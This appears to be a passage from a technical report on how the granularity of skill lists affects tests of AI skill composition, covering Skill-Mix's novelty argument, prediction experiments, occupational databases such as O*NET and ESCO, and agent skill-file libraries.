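The topics change the number of tasks more than any of the mergers except the one that reduces the list to eight categories. Each combination of skills can go with any of 100 topics, so the official list yields 7.9 billion possible tasks at k = 5. If a model's success doesn't depend on whether the text is about sewing or beekeeping, 99% of those tasks are redundant.

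### The claim that GPT-4 goes beyond its training text

Yu and colleagues used the test to argue that GPT-4 is more than a "stochastic parrot", by which they mean that it correctly combines skills and topics that never occurred together in its training text. The argument compares two numbers. Let T be the number of topics, L the number of sentences in the training text, p_s the average share of passages that show a given skill, and p_t the average share that deal with a given topic. If skills and topics occur independently, the number of passages that show k of the skills and one of the topics is at most

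C(N,k) × T × p_s^k × p_t × L

If α is the model's pass rate, the number of different tasks it can do is about

α × C(N,k) × T

Each passage in the training text can account for at most one of the model's successes, assuming it shows just one combination. At least a third of the successes must therefore be new if the first number is less than two thirds of the second. The number of combinations and the number of topics appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves the condition

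α > 1.5 × p_s^k × p_t × L

The final expression contains neither N nor C(N,k), so Yu and colleagues could have made the same argument with a list ten times as long, provided the average skill was equally common.

Skill-Mix estimated the frequencies by taking random three-sentence passages from RedPajama and asking GPT-4 whether a randomly chosen skill or topic was present. GPT-4 was asked 25 times about each passage, and the majority answer was used. With the 17 common skills left out, the skill frequency p_s was at most 0.0144 and the topic frequency p_t at most 0.0022. With RedPajama's 50 billion sentences as L, the right side of the condition is 10.2% for five skills and 0.15% for six. GPT-4's pass rates were 12% for five skills and 8% for six under the strictest grading, which excluded common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name. Both results meet the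 condition.

The result for five skills only just does. About 39 of every 100 random five-skill tasks avoid all 17 common skills, and a 12% pass rate on those 39 is roughly five successes. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere between about 4% and 27%. The comparison also depends on the size of the training text. RedPajama contains 1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* repeats the estimate for a training text of two trillion tokens and puts the chance that a given five-skill task already appears there at 11%. Compared with that figure, GPT-4's 12% implies that only a few per cent of its successes were new, and the paper notes that GPT-4 may have been trained on even more text.

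The result for six skills is much safer. Even if GPT-4 had succeeded only twice on those tasks, the lower end of the plausible range for its pass rate would be well above 0.15%. The condition would fail only if the training text were more than 50 times the size of RedPajama.

### How the grain of the list changes that claim

The length of the list cancels out, but the breadth of the skills still matters because it affects p_s. Suppose a tester merges the skills in pairs. If the two skills in each pair never occur in the same passage, their frequencies add, and the average frequency doubles. The right side of the condition contains that frequency to the power k, so it grows by a factor of 32 for k = 5 and 64 for k = 6. If the two skills always occur together, the average frequency stays the same. Merging in pairs can therefore at most double the average frequency, and it comes close to doing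 so when the paired skills are alternatives to each other.

| Version of the list | Pass rate needed at k = 5 | Pass rate needed at k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Each skill split into two equal kinds | 0.32% | 0.002% |
| As published | 10.2% | 0.15% |
| A quarter fewer skills | up to 43% | up to 0.8% |
| Skills merged in pairs | up to 327% | up to 9.4% |
| GPT-4's measured pass rate | 12% | 8% |

With the skills merged in pairs, neither of GPT-4's pass rates would be high enough to support the claim. The row for a quarter fewer skills corresponds to the rule that cut the printed list from 104 entries to 78, if that rule cuts the list of 84 in the same proportion. Under that rule, the claim holds for six skills but not for five. The five-skill claim fails if the average frequency rises by just 3%, from 0.0144 to 0.0149, while the six-skill claim still holds after a rise of almost 95%.

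However, GPT-4's pass rates would rise on a coarser list, because broader skills make easier tasks. A model asked for "a fallacy" can pick whichever one fits the topic. For six skills, the pass rate would only have to rise from 8% to about 9.5% to restore the claim, which seems likely. For five skills, the claim would fail even with a pass rate of 100%.

That failure wouldn't mean GPT-4 was repeating its training text. The condition is crude because it allows for every passage to show a different combination. With the skills merged in pairs, the training text would contain about 2.2 passages for each five-skill task. If those passages were scattered at random, some tasks would have several and about 11% would have none. A model would need to pass more than 89% of tasks to prove it had passed any of the tasks with none.

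Splitting skills has the opposite effect and can make the same model appear to produce new combinations. With the published list, a model would have to pass about 700% of four-skill tasks to show novelty, which is impossible, so GPT-4's results on those tasks can't show it. If each skill were split into two equally common kinds that never occur together, the required pass rate would fall to 44%. GPT-4 passed 48% of four-skill tasks under the strictest grading, so it would count as going beyond its training text if it did as well on the narrower skills. Whether a combination is new depends on how finely it is described, and with a fine enough description nearly every paragraph is new.

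Overlap also undermines the assumption that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues could check only for pairs. Multiplying p_s by itself is correct if the presence of one skill doesn't change the likelihood of another. But a passage that contains the accident fallacy always contains a statistical syllogism. If the fallacy were as common as the average skill, the two would occur together about 69 times as often as the formula assumes. One such pair among the 84 skills would raise the required pass rate for five skills from 10.2% to 12.2%, just above GPT-4's 12%. A check on random pairs could easily miss such a pair, because only about one in 200 pairs from the printed list overlaps in the strict sense.

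### From 101 skills to 558

In 2023, GPT-4 scored far higher than the other models, most of which struggled to combine even three skills. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the test. *Skill Neologisms* adds new vocabulary items to a model, training each one to improve a single skill while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It then uses Skill-Mix to check that separately trained items work together.

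Arora also co-authored a successor to Skill-Mix, *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can switch skills in the middle of a long task, for example from a mathematical derivation to planning a schedule that depends on its result. Its list of 558 skills in nine domains gives about 443 billion combinations of five, some 5,600 times as many as the official Skill-Mix list.

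For six of the domains, the researchers built the list from questions in existing datasets instead of textbooks. A language model labelled each question with three to five skills, a program grouped labels with similar meanings, and the researchers reviewed the groups by hand to keep the skills similarly specific across domains. For the other three domains, a language model wrote the list directly. The list has 186 skills in mathematics, 137 in science and only 14 in logic. Mathematics may really involve 13 times as many skills as logic, or its datasets may have given the labelling model more varied questions to describe.

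One of the 14 logic skills is deductive reasoning, which Skill-Mix splits into modus ponens, modus tollens, disjunctive syllogism, hypothetical syllogism and more. The list with the 14 logic skills is therefore coarser than Skill-Mix's in this area, and it is longer overall because it covers more subjects. Combining the two lists would count deduction once as a whole and several more times as separate parts.

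He and colleagues treat the order of skills as part of the combination, because switching from planning to mathematics may be harder than switching the other way. They measure the difficulty of a switch by comparing a reference model's accuracy on the two skills separately with its accuracy when one follows the other:

difficulty = (average separate accuracy + 0.1) / (accuracy in sequence + 0.1)

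If the model scores 80% and 60% on two skills separately but averages 50% when using them in sequence, the difficulty is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. A value of 1 means that switching between the skills does not itself lower the model's score.

Most of the 12 models tested did score lower on tasks with harder switches, although the strongest lost little. Claude Opus 4.7, which was also the reference model, scored 72.2% on tasks with easy switches and 68.6% on tasks with hard ones. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, fell from 32.4% to 26.0%. The test had 300 tasks of two to ten steps each.

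The 558 skills form 310,806 ordered pairs. He and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each pair from switches between a skill and a whole domain, rather than measuring it directly. With nine domains, there are only 5,022 skill-domain pairings, about one for every 62 ordered pairs of skills. The estimate treats all the skills in the target domain as interchangeable, so a switch into geometric proofs gets the same difficulty as a switch into trigonometric functions, even if one is much harder than the other.

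## Experiments on whether new combinations need separate tests

A new combination needs its own test only if results on other combinations don't predict its result. Experiments since 2023 suggest that testers can often predict the average result on new combinations, provided they work from results on other combinations and not on single skills. Predicting which combinations will go wrong is much harder.

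### Practice on some combinations helps with others

*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* examined whether training a small model on some combinations of skills makes it better at others. The researchers had GPT-4 do Skill-Mix tasks with one, two or three skills and kept the 13,957 texts that earned full marks. They then trained two small models, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, on these texts.

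All the texts with two or three skills used a group of 53 literary and rhetorical skills. The 48 held-out skills, from areas such as logic, theory of mind and common sense, appeared only in texts with a single skill, so the models never practised combining them. The table gives the share of tasks with held-out skills on which each model earned full marks.

| Texts used in training | LLaMA, k = 1 | LLaMA, k = 3 | LLaMA, k = 4 | Mistral, k = 1 | Mistral, k = 3 | Mistral, k = 4 |
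|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4% | 1% | 85% | 8% | 1% |
| One skill each | 87% | 5% | 1% | 97% | 20% | 5% |
| One or two skills | 95% | 25% | 5% | 97% | 37% | 17% |
| One, two or three skills | 96% | 37% | 9% | 97% | 49% | 26% |

Both models improved on combinations of four skills, although no training text had more than three. Training on single skills helped much less with combinations. It raised LLaMA's score on single skills from 46% to 87%, but its score on sets of three only from 4% to 5%. A tester who had measured only single skills and assumed that they succeed independently would have predicted a score of about 66% on sets of three.

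Training on texts that combined more skills also raised LLaMA's scores more. The researchers trained one copy of the model on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills, and another on 8,000 texts that included about 2,000 with three. When they tested both on four skills drawn from the full list, the first copy scored 1% and the second scored 11%.

GPT-4 wrote the training texts and graded the results, so it might have favoured writing like its own. To check, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus grade the answers too. On sets of three skills from the full list, LLaMA's score rose from 2% to 33% by GPT-4's grades and from 7% to 57% by Claude's. Both sets of grades show an improvement, but they differ on its size.

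The researchers conclude that the models learned a general "meta-skill" of combining skills. If they are right, a model's results on one batch of combinations are a good guide to its results on another, because both depend on the same ability. The results on mixed sets fit this reading. About three quarters of random sets of three from the full list mix the 53 practised skills, which are literary or rhetorical, with held-out ones, and no training text did that. LLaMA scored 33% on sets from the full list, compared with 24% on the practised skills and 37% on the held-out ones, so mixing the two groups didn't noticeably lower its score.

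The paper cautions that all these skills are "near relatives". Every task is to write a few sentences with certain features, and a model that has learned to fit a syllogism and a metaphor into one paragraph may still struggle to combine programming with negotiation. The scores are also averages over many combinations, so the models could still fail every time on a few of them.

### Predicting GPT-4's scores from its average

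In 2023, Yu and colleagues published GPT-4 results that allow a rough check on whether skills fail independently. For each number of requested skills, k, they report the average share of those skills that GPT-4 showed and the share of tasks on which it earned full marks. If skills fail independently and are equally hard, the second share should be about the first raised to the power k.

| k | Average share of skills shown | That share to the power k | Full marks | Share for k = 2 to the power k |
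|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .96 | .92 | .94 | .92 |
| 3 | .88 | .68 | .68 | .88 |
| 4 | .88 | .60 | .52 | .85 |
| 5 | .86 | .47 | .36 | .82 |
| 6 | .84 | .35 | .29 | .78 |

The third column is always within 11 percentage points of the observed result. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, the same calculation is within about three points for two to five skills.

However, the calculation isn't a real prediction, because both measures come from the same texts. To learn that GPT-4 shows 84% of the skills when given six, a tester has to run the six-skill tasks, which already give the share with full marks. Both measures also give zero to a text that is off topic, incoherent or too long, and both use the best of three attempts. The last column is closer to what a tester would need, because it uses only the results on pairs. It predicts full marks on 78% of six-skill tasks, but GPT-4 got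 full marks on 29%.

The fit also gets worse under stricter grading. Under the strictest version, GPT-4 showed 79% of the skills at k = 5. That rate predicts full marks on 31% of tasks, but GPT-4 earned them on 12%, about seven fewer tasks.

### Rules followed alone and together

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) ran a proper prediction test with instructions instead of skills. They gave models a writing task with up to ten rules from a list of 15, such as including a keyword or using bullet points. In a second test, models had to write a short computer program that followed up to six style rules. Software checked whether the answer obeyed each rule.

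The researchers fitted several prediction methods to part of the data and tested them on the rest. No set of five writing rules or three programming rules appeared in both parts. The table shows each method's average error, in percentage points, in predicting how often a model would obey all the rules at once.

| Basis of the prediction | 5 writing rules | 10 writing rules | 3 programming rules | 6 programming rules |
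|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on each rule alone, multiplied | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
| Success on each rule among others, multiplied | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Number of rules only | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Multiplying success rates works well when the rates come from prompts with the same number of rules, but badly when they come from rules tested alone. GPT-4's Skill-Mix scores show the same pattern. The last method fits a curve to the number of rules in the prompt, regardless of which rules they are, and about 500 examples were enough to make it reliable for the writing test. Fifteen rules form 3,003 sets of five, though some sets contain conflicting rules. A tester who wants the average result can skip nearly all of them.

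The method is less reliable for prompts longer than those it was fitted to. A curve based on prompts with up to five rules missed the result for ten rules by 15 points on average, while one based on up to nine rules missed it by three.

These errors are in the average over many prompts, and individual rules can behave very differently. One programming rule limits the number of characters per line. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro obeyed it 99% of the time when it was the only rule and 20% of the time alongside five others. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2%. The drop may be due to just one other rule, which requires a standard licence notice. A model that copies the notice with long lines will break the character limit, although it could obey both rules by splitting the lines. If that is the cause, testing those two rules together would have revealed the problem.

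### When the steps are of different kinds

Failures also occur when one step depends on the result of another. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures these failures by the compositionality gap, the share of examples in which a model gets both steps right separately but the combined question wrong. For example, a model may correctly name a book's author and give that author's birth year, but fail when asked directly for the birth year of the book's author. Earlier researchers found the gap in the GPT-3 family, and the 2025 paper confirms it in newer models.

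The size of the gap depends on which kinds of steps a question combines. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that need one commonsense step and one arithmetic step. In one, a garage contains a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and all electrical items must go into a cabinet. To count the items that go in, a model has to identify the electrical ones and then add them up, which gives five.

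All 61 models the researchers tested had a large gap. For a representative 16, the table compares how often a model solved both steps separately with how often it solved the whole question. The other two tests combine steps of the same kind.

| Test | Steps combined | Both steps solved separately | Whole question solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCoMa | Common sense and arithmetic | 80% | 51% |
| Bamboogle | Two facts | 53% | 52% |
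| MultiArith | Two calculations | Near 100% | Less than one point lower |

People without special training solved both steps of AgentCoMa questions 79% of the time and the whole question 83%. The extra length of the combined questions explained only a small part of the models' difficulty. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of two models the researchers examined internally, the neurons most relevant to the combined questions overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic step but by only 3% with those for the common-sense step. The model seems to have treated the questions as plain arithmetic.

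This is strong evidence that results on separate steps can't replace results on combinations. But a tester could easily find this failure. On a coarse list of skills, common sense with arithmetic is a single pair, and a few dozen questions would have revealed the problem in any of these models.

The two Bamboogle percentages are almost equal, but they hide cases where success on the steps did not predict success on the whole question. The models failed 48% of the combined questions, and in up to a fifth of those failures they had solved both steps separately. That is up to nine questions in every hundred. The averages still match because the models also answered some combined questions correctly after getting one of the steps wrong.

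Combining skills still lowers accuracy in newer models, but by less. In a 2026 benchmark covering 558 skills, He and colleagues compared questions that use one skill with the same kinds of questions inside longer tasks that switch between skills. Average accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower in the longer tasks, depending on the model, and about 4 to 5 points lower for the three strongest models. The score rose in eight of the 60 comparisons in their detailed results, which cover 12 models in five domains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, went from 47% to 59% on logic.

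The difficulty of a domain also did not predict how hard it was to combine with others. Science was among the easier domains when tested separately, but switching into or out of it was the hardest. Four of the stronger models failed 9–17% of the steps in a longer task that they had solved in isolation. In 31–62% of these new failures, the model named a skill from the wrong domain, often because it continued with the kind of reasoning the previous step had needed. This helps explain the failures, but testers can see it only after running the task.

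In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models examples of simple tasks in the prompt and then asked them to do a task that combined the simple ones. The examples sometimes lowered performance, because the models had trouble recognising which skills to use and putting them together correctly.

### Shortcuts for choosing and estimating combinations

He and colleagues' estimate of how hard it is to switch between two skills is the product of two measurements, each involving one skill and one domain:

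difficulty of a → b ≈ (difficulty of a → domain of b) × (difficulty of domain of a → b)

The first factor treats all the skills in the target domain as interchangeable, while the second gives each target skill its own difficulty. With five two-step questions per measurement, this takes about 25,000 questions in each direction, instead of about 1.6 million for all pairs. But the formula assumes that leaving one skill and starting another are separate problems, so the estimate will not show a clash between two particular skills if each works well with the rest of the other's domain.

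The method that Wei and colleagues use to choose training examples, called STEPS, is another shortcut. It links skills more strongly the more often they occur together and arranges the resulting network in a tree of smaller and larger groups. When adding a skill to a combination, the method calculates how much new structure it brings:

gain = sum over groups A of (g_A / V) × log(V_parent / V_A)

Here V is the total link weight in the network, V_A is the link weight belonging to the skills in group A, V_parent is the link weight belonging to the skills in the next larger group, and g_A is the weight of the links that leave A. The sum starts with the new skill and stops just below the smallest group that also contains the skills already chosen. If the new skill is closely related to those skills, the sum has few terms, so the gain is usually low.

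Choosing combinations only by the highest gain works badly because it groups skills that have little to do with each other. Training Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct on such combinations lowered its WildBench score from 45.4 to 35.1. STEPS therefore searches among related skills first and gradually widens the search. Training on the combinations it found gave a score of 45.7, only 0.3 points higher than with no extra training, although other models improved more.

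The gain depends on how often people ask for skills together, not on test results. It can help a tester spread a limited number of tests across different parts of a list, but a low gain isn't evidence that a combination is safe to skip.

Wei and colleagues also used STEPS to build a test for agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 8.69 out of 10 on tasks with two skills, 8.66 with six and 8.17 with seven. Adding skills therefore seems to make little difference to a strong model, but average scores can hide a steep fall in complete successes, as they did for GPT-4 on Skill-Mix.

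### Predicting the exceptions

A tester who wants to know how well a model usually does need not test combinations separately if a method can predict the average result. When the goal is to find dangerous failures, the tester can skip a combination only if the method would also show when that combination departs from the average.

Suppose a model handles 100 skills well but always fails when two particular skills are needed together. That pair occurs in 152,096 of the roughly 75 million combinations of five skills, or 0.2% of them. The failures lower the model's average success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, far less than the two-to-four-point errors of Harada and colleagues' best methods. A prediction could therefore miss every one of these failures and still be as accurate as theirs.

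Testing all 4,950 pairs would find the problem. The tester could then predict the failure of all 152,096 larger combinations without running them, so they would be redundant for this purpose. If the failure occurred only when three skills were combined, every pair would pass, and the tester would have to check 161,700 sets of three. The number of redundant combinations therefore depends on how many skills it takes to cause a failure, which can't be determined from the average.

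The tester also has to tell exceptions from chance failures. If a model normally succeeds on 90% of attempts at any pair, it has a 1% chance of failing two attempts in a row. If the tester tries each of 4,950 pairs twice, about 50 would fail both times by chance, which is few enough to test again.

A pair of skills that passes a separate test may still fail in a larger task, because earlier steps can give it inputs that the test never used. For single skills, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* treats each use as the skill together with its input, and shows that a low error rate on separate tasks puts no limit on errors in situations that arise only in combined tasks. For example, a model that subtracts two-digit numbers perfectly may fail when an earlier step produces nine-digit numbers. Predicting exceptions therefore requires tests that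 cover the inputs a skill will receive from other skills, and a list of skill names doesn't identify those inputs.

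## Job databases and libraries of agent skills

Testers can also use a skill list that someone else maintains. Governments have catalogued the skills and tasks of human jobs for decades, and programmers now publish tens of thousands of instruction files for AI agents, which they call skills. These lists range from fewer than 20 items to about 80,000. A list of 17 skills has 6,188 possible combinations of five, while a list of 80,000 has about 2.7 × 10^22.

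### One database, several lengths

The Occupational Information Network, or O\*NET, is the US Department of Labor's database of what people do at work and what the work requires of them. The National Research Council's 2010 review of the database, *A Database for a Changing Economy*, calls it a taxonomy of terms for describing occupations. An occupation is broader than a job. "Commercial aircraft pilot", for example, covers many jobs at different kinds of organisation.

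Only one part of O\*NET lists general skills, and it has 35 of them. Ten are *Essential Skills* that most jobs need, such as reading, writing and mathematics. The other 25 are *Transferable Skills* that people can use across different jobs, such as communication and problem solving. Each skill is a trait of the worker, and O\*NET rates it on two scales for 910 occupations. A nurse and a music director both have to listen carefully, and O\*NET records any difference between them in the ratings instead of adding a second skill.

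Work activities form a separate list with three levels of detail, and tasks sit below the most detailed level. For example, one of a music director's tasks is to study scores and learn the music in detail. This task falls under the detailed activity of studying musical compositions, which belongs to the intermediate activity of studying artistic productions. That activity belongs to the general activity of getting information.

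O\*NET's *Browse by Work Activities* lists 41 general activities, and its *GWAs to IWAs* lists 332 intermediate ones. Its *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* lists 2,087 detailed activities, and the August 2026 release of its *Task Statements* lists 18,838 tasks.

Each detailed activity belongs to exactly one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity to exactly one general activity. But one task statement can describe several detailed activities. O\*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* has 24,087 links between tasks and detailed activities, at least 5,249 more links than tasks.

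Each task statement also belongs to exactly one occupation, so a duty that two occupations share appears as two tasks. For example, teachers at different kinds of school all prepare lessons, but each occupation has its own statement for it. Detailed activities group such statements together. O\*NET's *Summary Report* (2003) presents them as describing work that occupations share. *O\*NET Work Activities Project Technical Report* (Hansen, Norton and colleagues, 2014) describes how a later project revised the activities to make them more useful for exploring careers.

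The 18,838 tasks form about 2 × 10^19 combinations of five, but very few would come up in one person's work. O\*NET has detailed data on 923 occupations, an average of about 20 tasks each. If every occupation had exactly 20, there would be about 14 million combinations of five tasks from the same occupation. Testers can't ignore combinations that span occupations, because an AI model isn't confined to one, but O\*NET provides no evidence that anyone needs those combinations.

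O\*NET's *Software Skills* file has 31,821 rows but fewer distinct skills, because each row pairs an occupation with a piece of software. A spreadsheet program that 300 occupations use would fill 300 rows. Similarly, the 35 general skills fill 63,700 rows, one for each combination of skill, occupation and scale.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has made a shorter list of 17 skill categories from the same database. The Oregon Employment Department's *A Look at New Skills Data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics* explains that BLS developed the categories using comments from prospective users and factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures which rise and fall together. BLS counts something as a skill only if people learn it, apply it in action, use it in employment and can use it in many occupations. O\*NET's tasks don't meet the last condition because each belongs to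 a single occupation.

The 17 categories are based on statistics about jobs. If jobs that demand a lot of one skill usually demand a lot of another, it makes sense to merge the two in a career guide, but an AI model with one skill may not have the other.

### Lists from Europe and from job advertisements

ESCO, the European Commission's classification of skills and occupations, defines skills much more narrowly than O\*NET does. Version 1.2, published in 2024, has 13,939 entries for skills and knowledge, compared with O\*NET's 35 skills. One ESCO entry, managing musical staff, is closer to an O\*NET activity than to an O\*NET skill. ESCO marks entries as essential or optional for particular occupations. Knowledge of a subject and the activities that draw on it can be separate entries, so some entries overlap.

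Commercial lists can be even longer. The labour-market data company Lightcast lists more than 30,000 skills, which it collects from sources such as job advertisements and résumés. Employers often ask for a particular program or certificate by name, so a list built from their wording divides skills more finely than a government list does.

In *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) extract O\*NET's categories from job advertisements to get current data in a public format. They write that O\*NET's reliance on surveys limits how often it can update its data. Advertisements are more current, but outsiders often have trouble getting the data or finding out how a provider processed it, and providers don't follow a common standard.

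Developers of AI tests use occupational lists mainly to decide which work to sample. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues chose nine large sectors of the US economy and 44 occupations within them that account for a large share of wages. They used O\*NET's task statements to select occupations that are mostly knowledge work, defined as those in which at least 60% of tasks involve no physical labour. Experienced professionals then wrote 30 test tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on work they had done.

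A GDPval task might ask for a legal brief, which takes several skills, but nobody had to list those skills or count their combinations. The professionals who wrote the tasks chose realistic pieces of work, and those choices determined which skills each task combines. The fraction of possible combinations that the 1,320 tasks cover is therefore unknown, but the tasks can still show how well a model does the kind of work the professionals chose.

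### Instruction files for AI agents

An agent skill is a written set of instructions, sometimes with scripts attached, that an AI agent loads when a task requires it. "Skill" here means the document rather than an ability. The 651 packages that Wang and colleagues checked for dangerous pairs were skills in this sense.

Kang, Cho and Kim (2026), in *SkillRet*, assembled a much larger library to test how well software can find the right file for a request. They started with 22,795 listings from a community website that indexes public agent skills on the code-sharing site GitHub. They removed three for lack of a usable description, 1,319 for containing too much non-Latin text, 255 because of their licences, and 994 unlicensed copies of those 255. They then removed 1,547 files whose text matched another file's apart from capitals and punctuation, and 867 that shared a name and description with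 another. That left 17,810 files.

Plain text matching identified 3,408 of the listings, or 15%, as copies. The language and licence filters removed another 1,574 for reasons unrelated to what counts as a skill; a file in Chinese, for example, can guide an agent as well as one in English.

Text matching can't catch two files that do the same job in different words. Kang and colleagues looked for such pairs among 6,660 files they had set aside for evaluation. For each file, a program found the others closest in meaning, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether one could replace the other. This audit removed about a tenth of the files, leaving 6,006. If the whole library shrank by the same proportion, it would have about 40% fewer combinations of five. The researchers also dropped 1,027 skills that no accepted test request needed, leaving 16,129 in the final benchmark.

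Software engineering accounts for 62.2% of the library's 17,810 files and information retrieval for 3.1%. The proportions reflect what programmers like to publish. If a tester drew five files at random, three or more would be about software engineering 72% of the time, so a tester who sampled combinations evenly from the library would mostly be testing programming.

To help sort the files, the researchers had a language model label each one with one of 13 actions, such as "debug" or "deploy", and one of 14 objects, such as "database" or "documentation". That allows 182 pairs, or types of skill, and 44 of them cover 80% of the library. The labels are sometimes too coarse, and would have put a marketing-campaign planner under software engineering, for example. The researchers used the labels to draft their categories, but had a model assign each file by reading its name and description.

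*SkillRet* also gives some idea of how many combinations make sense. To create each test request, a program drew one, two or three skills at random, each number equally often, and a language model wrote a message from a user who needed all of them. The model could reject a combination that made no sense in any realistic situation. Of the evaluation requests that passed this check and later ones, 46% needed one skill, 40% two and 13% three, which suggests many random sets of three have no realistic use. But a different model wrote the training requests, and those stayed evenly divided among one, two and three skills, so the share of sensible combinations may depend on which model judges them.

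An agent can only combine skill files that it finds. With a standard search model, the top ten results included the right file for 84% of requests that needed one skill, but all three files for only 2% of requests that needed three. If the model had found each of the three files independently at the 84% rate, it would have found all three about 59% of the time. After training for this purpose, the same model succeeded on 92% of one-skill requests and 42% of three-skill requests. The problem matters more in large libraries, and Kang and colleagues cite one with roughly 80,000 files.

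### Whether a file adds an ability

A skill file doesn't necessarily enable an agent to do anything new. Kang and colleagues connected their search model to an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 and gave the agent 80 command-line tasks. It succeeded 65.8% of the time with the library and 65.5% without it, although the library cut the cost by 10%. They also cite an earlier study of software-engineering skills in which most files improved results little or not at all.

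Files that experts write for a particular task help much more. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*, took 30 tasks from SkillsBench, a set of agent tasks with expert-written skill files. They ran each task five times under six conditions: no files, the original files, and four rewritten versions. The rewritten versions ranged from general principles to a detailed checklist, with two in between, one with a worked example and one without.

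GPT-5.5 succeeded in 31.3% of attempts without the files and in 58.0% to 67.3% with them, a gain of 26.7 to 36.0 percentage points. DeepSeek V4-Flash gained 18.0 to 26.0 points. The level of detail in the files mattered much less. The checklist did 0.7 points better than the general principles for GPT-5.5 and 6.7 points worse for DeepSeek, and the worked example added about one point for each model. These differences between levels of detail could all be due to chance. But with only 30 tasks, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 8 to 16 points, so it doesn't rule out a moderate effect of detail.

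The experiment shows that a library of files can easily grow without any new content. The 30 tasks came with 88 original files, and the rewriting produced 352 more. Someone who counted every file as a skill would have 440 skills, five versions of each original. Under the m^k rule for splitting skills into kinds, each combination of five skills would become 5^5, or 3,125, combinations.

Whether the versions are interchangeable depends on the model. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, wrote the same principles at three levels of detail and tested them with four sizes of the open model Qwen3 on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The smallest model did best with the moderate version and the two largest with the detailed one. The second smallest did best with no skill, solving 32.1% of the tasks, compared with 25.0% when it had a standard skill library.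 The library's instructions led it to explore and deliberate when it would otherwise have acted directly.

That gap is only ten tasks out of 140, which could be chance. But this model solved 57.9% of the tasks after the researchers had a stronger model rewrite the skills for it, using its failures as a guide. The rewriting changed the advice as well as the level of detail, so the gain isn't due to the level of detail alone. For a tester, this means two files for the same job may count as one skill for one model and two for another.

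### Counting the operations inside one file

A single skill file can contain many operations, and testers have begun to count those too. Alibaba Cloud publishes skills that guide agents through work on its servers. *Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?* (Si, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company checks whether each skill's own tests cover all of its instructions. Three AI agents independently list the operations, and human reviewers then merge, split, add or delete items. The score is the share of listed operations that at least one test should exercise, and a skill needs 80% to proceed to further testing.

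The company's explicit rule is that two instructions count as the same operation only if they have the same action, condition and expected result. It therefore merges paraphrases but counts a command twice if it serves two different situations.

One skill, for example, deploys an application. It tells the agent to look for a suitable private network, ask the user whether to reuse it or create a new one, follow the user's choice, deploy the application and check that it works. Si and colleagues count six operations because they treat choosing the old network, choosing a new one and creating the new one as separate operations. A test in which the user reuses the old network covers four of the six, or 67%, which is too low to pass. If the reviewers had merged choosing a new network with creating it, the same test would cover four of five, or 80%, and the skill would pass.

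Of 157 skills that went through this check, 57 scored below 80% at first, although the median was 91.3%. A public sample of 32 skills and 123 tests has 1,712 records, one for each operation in each test, which gives an average of about 14 operations per skill. Fourteen operations form 2,002 combinations of five, but a set of tests can score 100% even if two particular operations never occur together, because the score requires only that each operation appear in some test. Si and colleagues have not yet measured how consistently reviewers draw up the lists, so a different team might arrive at a different number.

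### The lists side by side

| List | N | C(N,3) | C(N,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRet, main categories | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Operations in one Alibaba Cloud skill (average) | 14 | 364 | 2,002 |
| BLS skill categories | 17 | 680 | 6,188 |
| SkillRet, subcategories | 18 | 816 | 8,568 |
| O\*NET skills | 35 | 6,545 | 324,632 |
| O\*NET general activities | 41 | 10,660 | 749,398 |
| Original skill files for 30 SkillsBench tasks | 88 | 109,736 | 39,175,752 |
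| SkillRet, pairs of action and object | 182 | 988,260 | 1.6 × 10^9 |
| O\*NET intermediate activities | 332 | 6,044,060 | 3.3 × 10^10 |
| O\*NET detailed activities | 2,087 | 1.5 × 10^9 | 3.3 × 10^14 |
| ESCO skills and knowledge | 13,939 | 4.5 × 10^11 | 4.4 × 10^18 |
| SkillRet, final benchmark | 16,129 | 7.0 × 10^11 | 9.1 × 10^18 |
| SkillRet, after filtering | 17,810 | 9.4 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^19 |
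| O\*NET tasks | 18,838 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 2.0 × 10^19 |
| SkillRet, original listings | 22,795 | 2.0 × 10^12 | 5.1 × 10^19 |
| Lightcast skills | over 30,000 | over 4.5 × 10^12 | over 2.0 × 10^20 |
| Largest agent library cited in SkillRet | about 80,000 | 8.5 × 10^13 | 2.7 × 10^22 |

O\*NET gets most of its additional activities by splitting general ones into more specific kinds. For example, studying a musical score and reading a legal file are both ways of getting information. The list grows from 41 general activities to 2,087 detailed ones, about 51 times as many, and the number of five-activity combinations grows by a factor of about 440 million.

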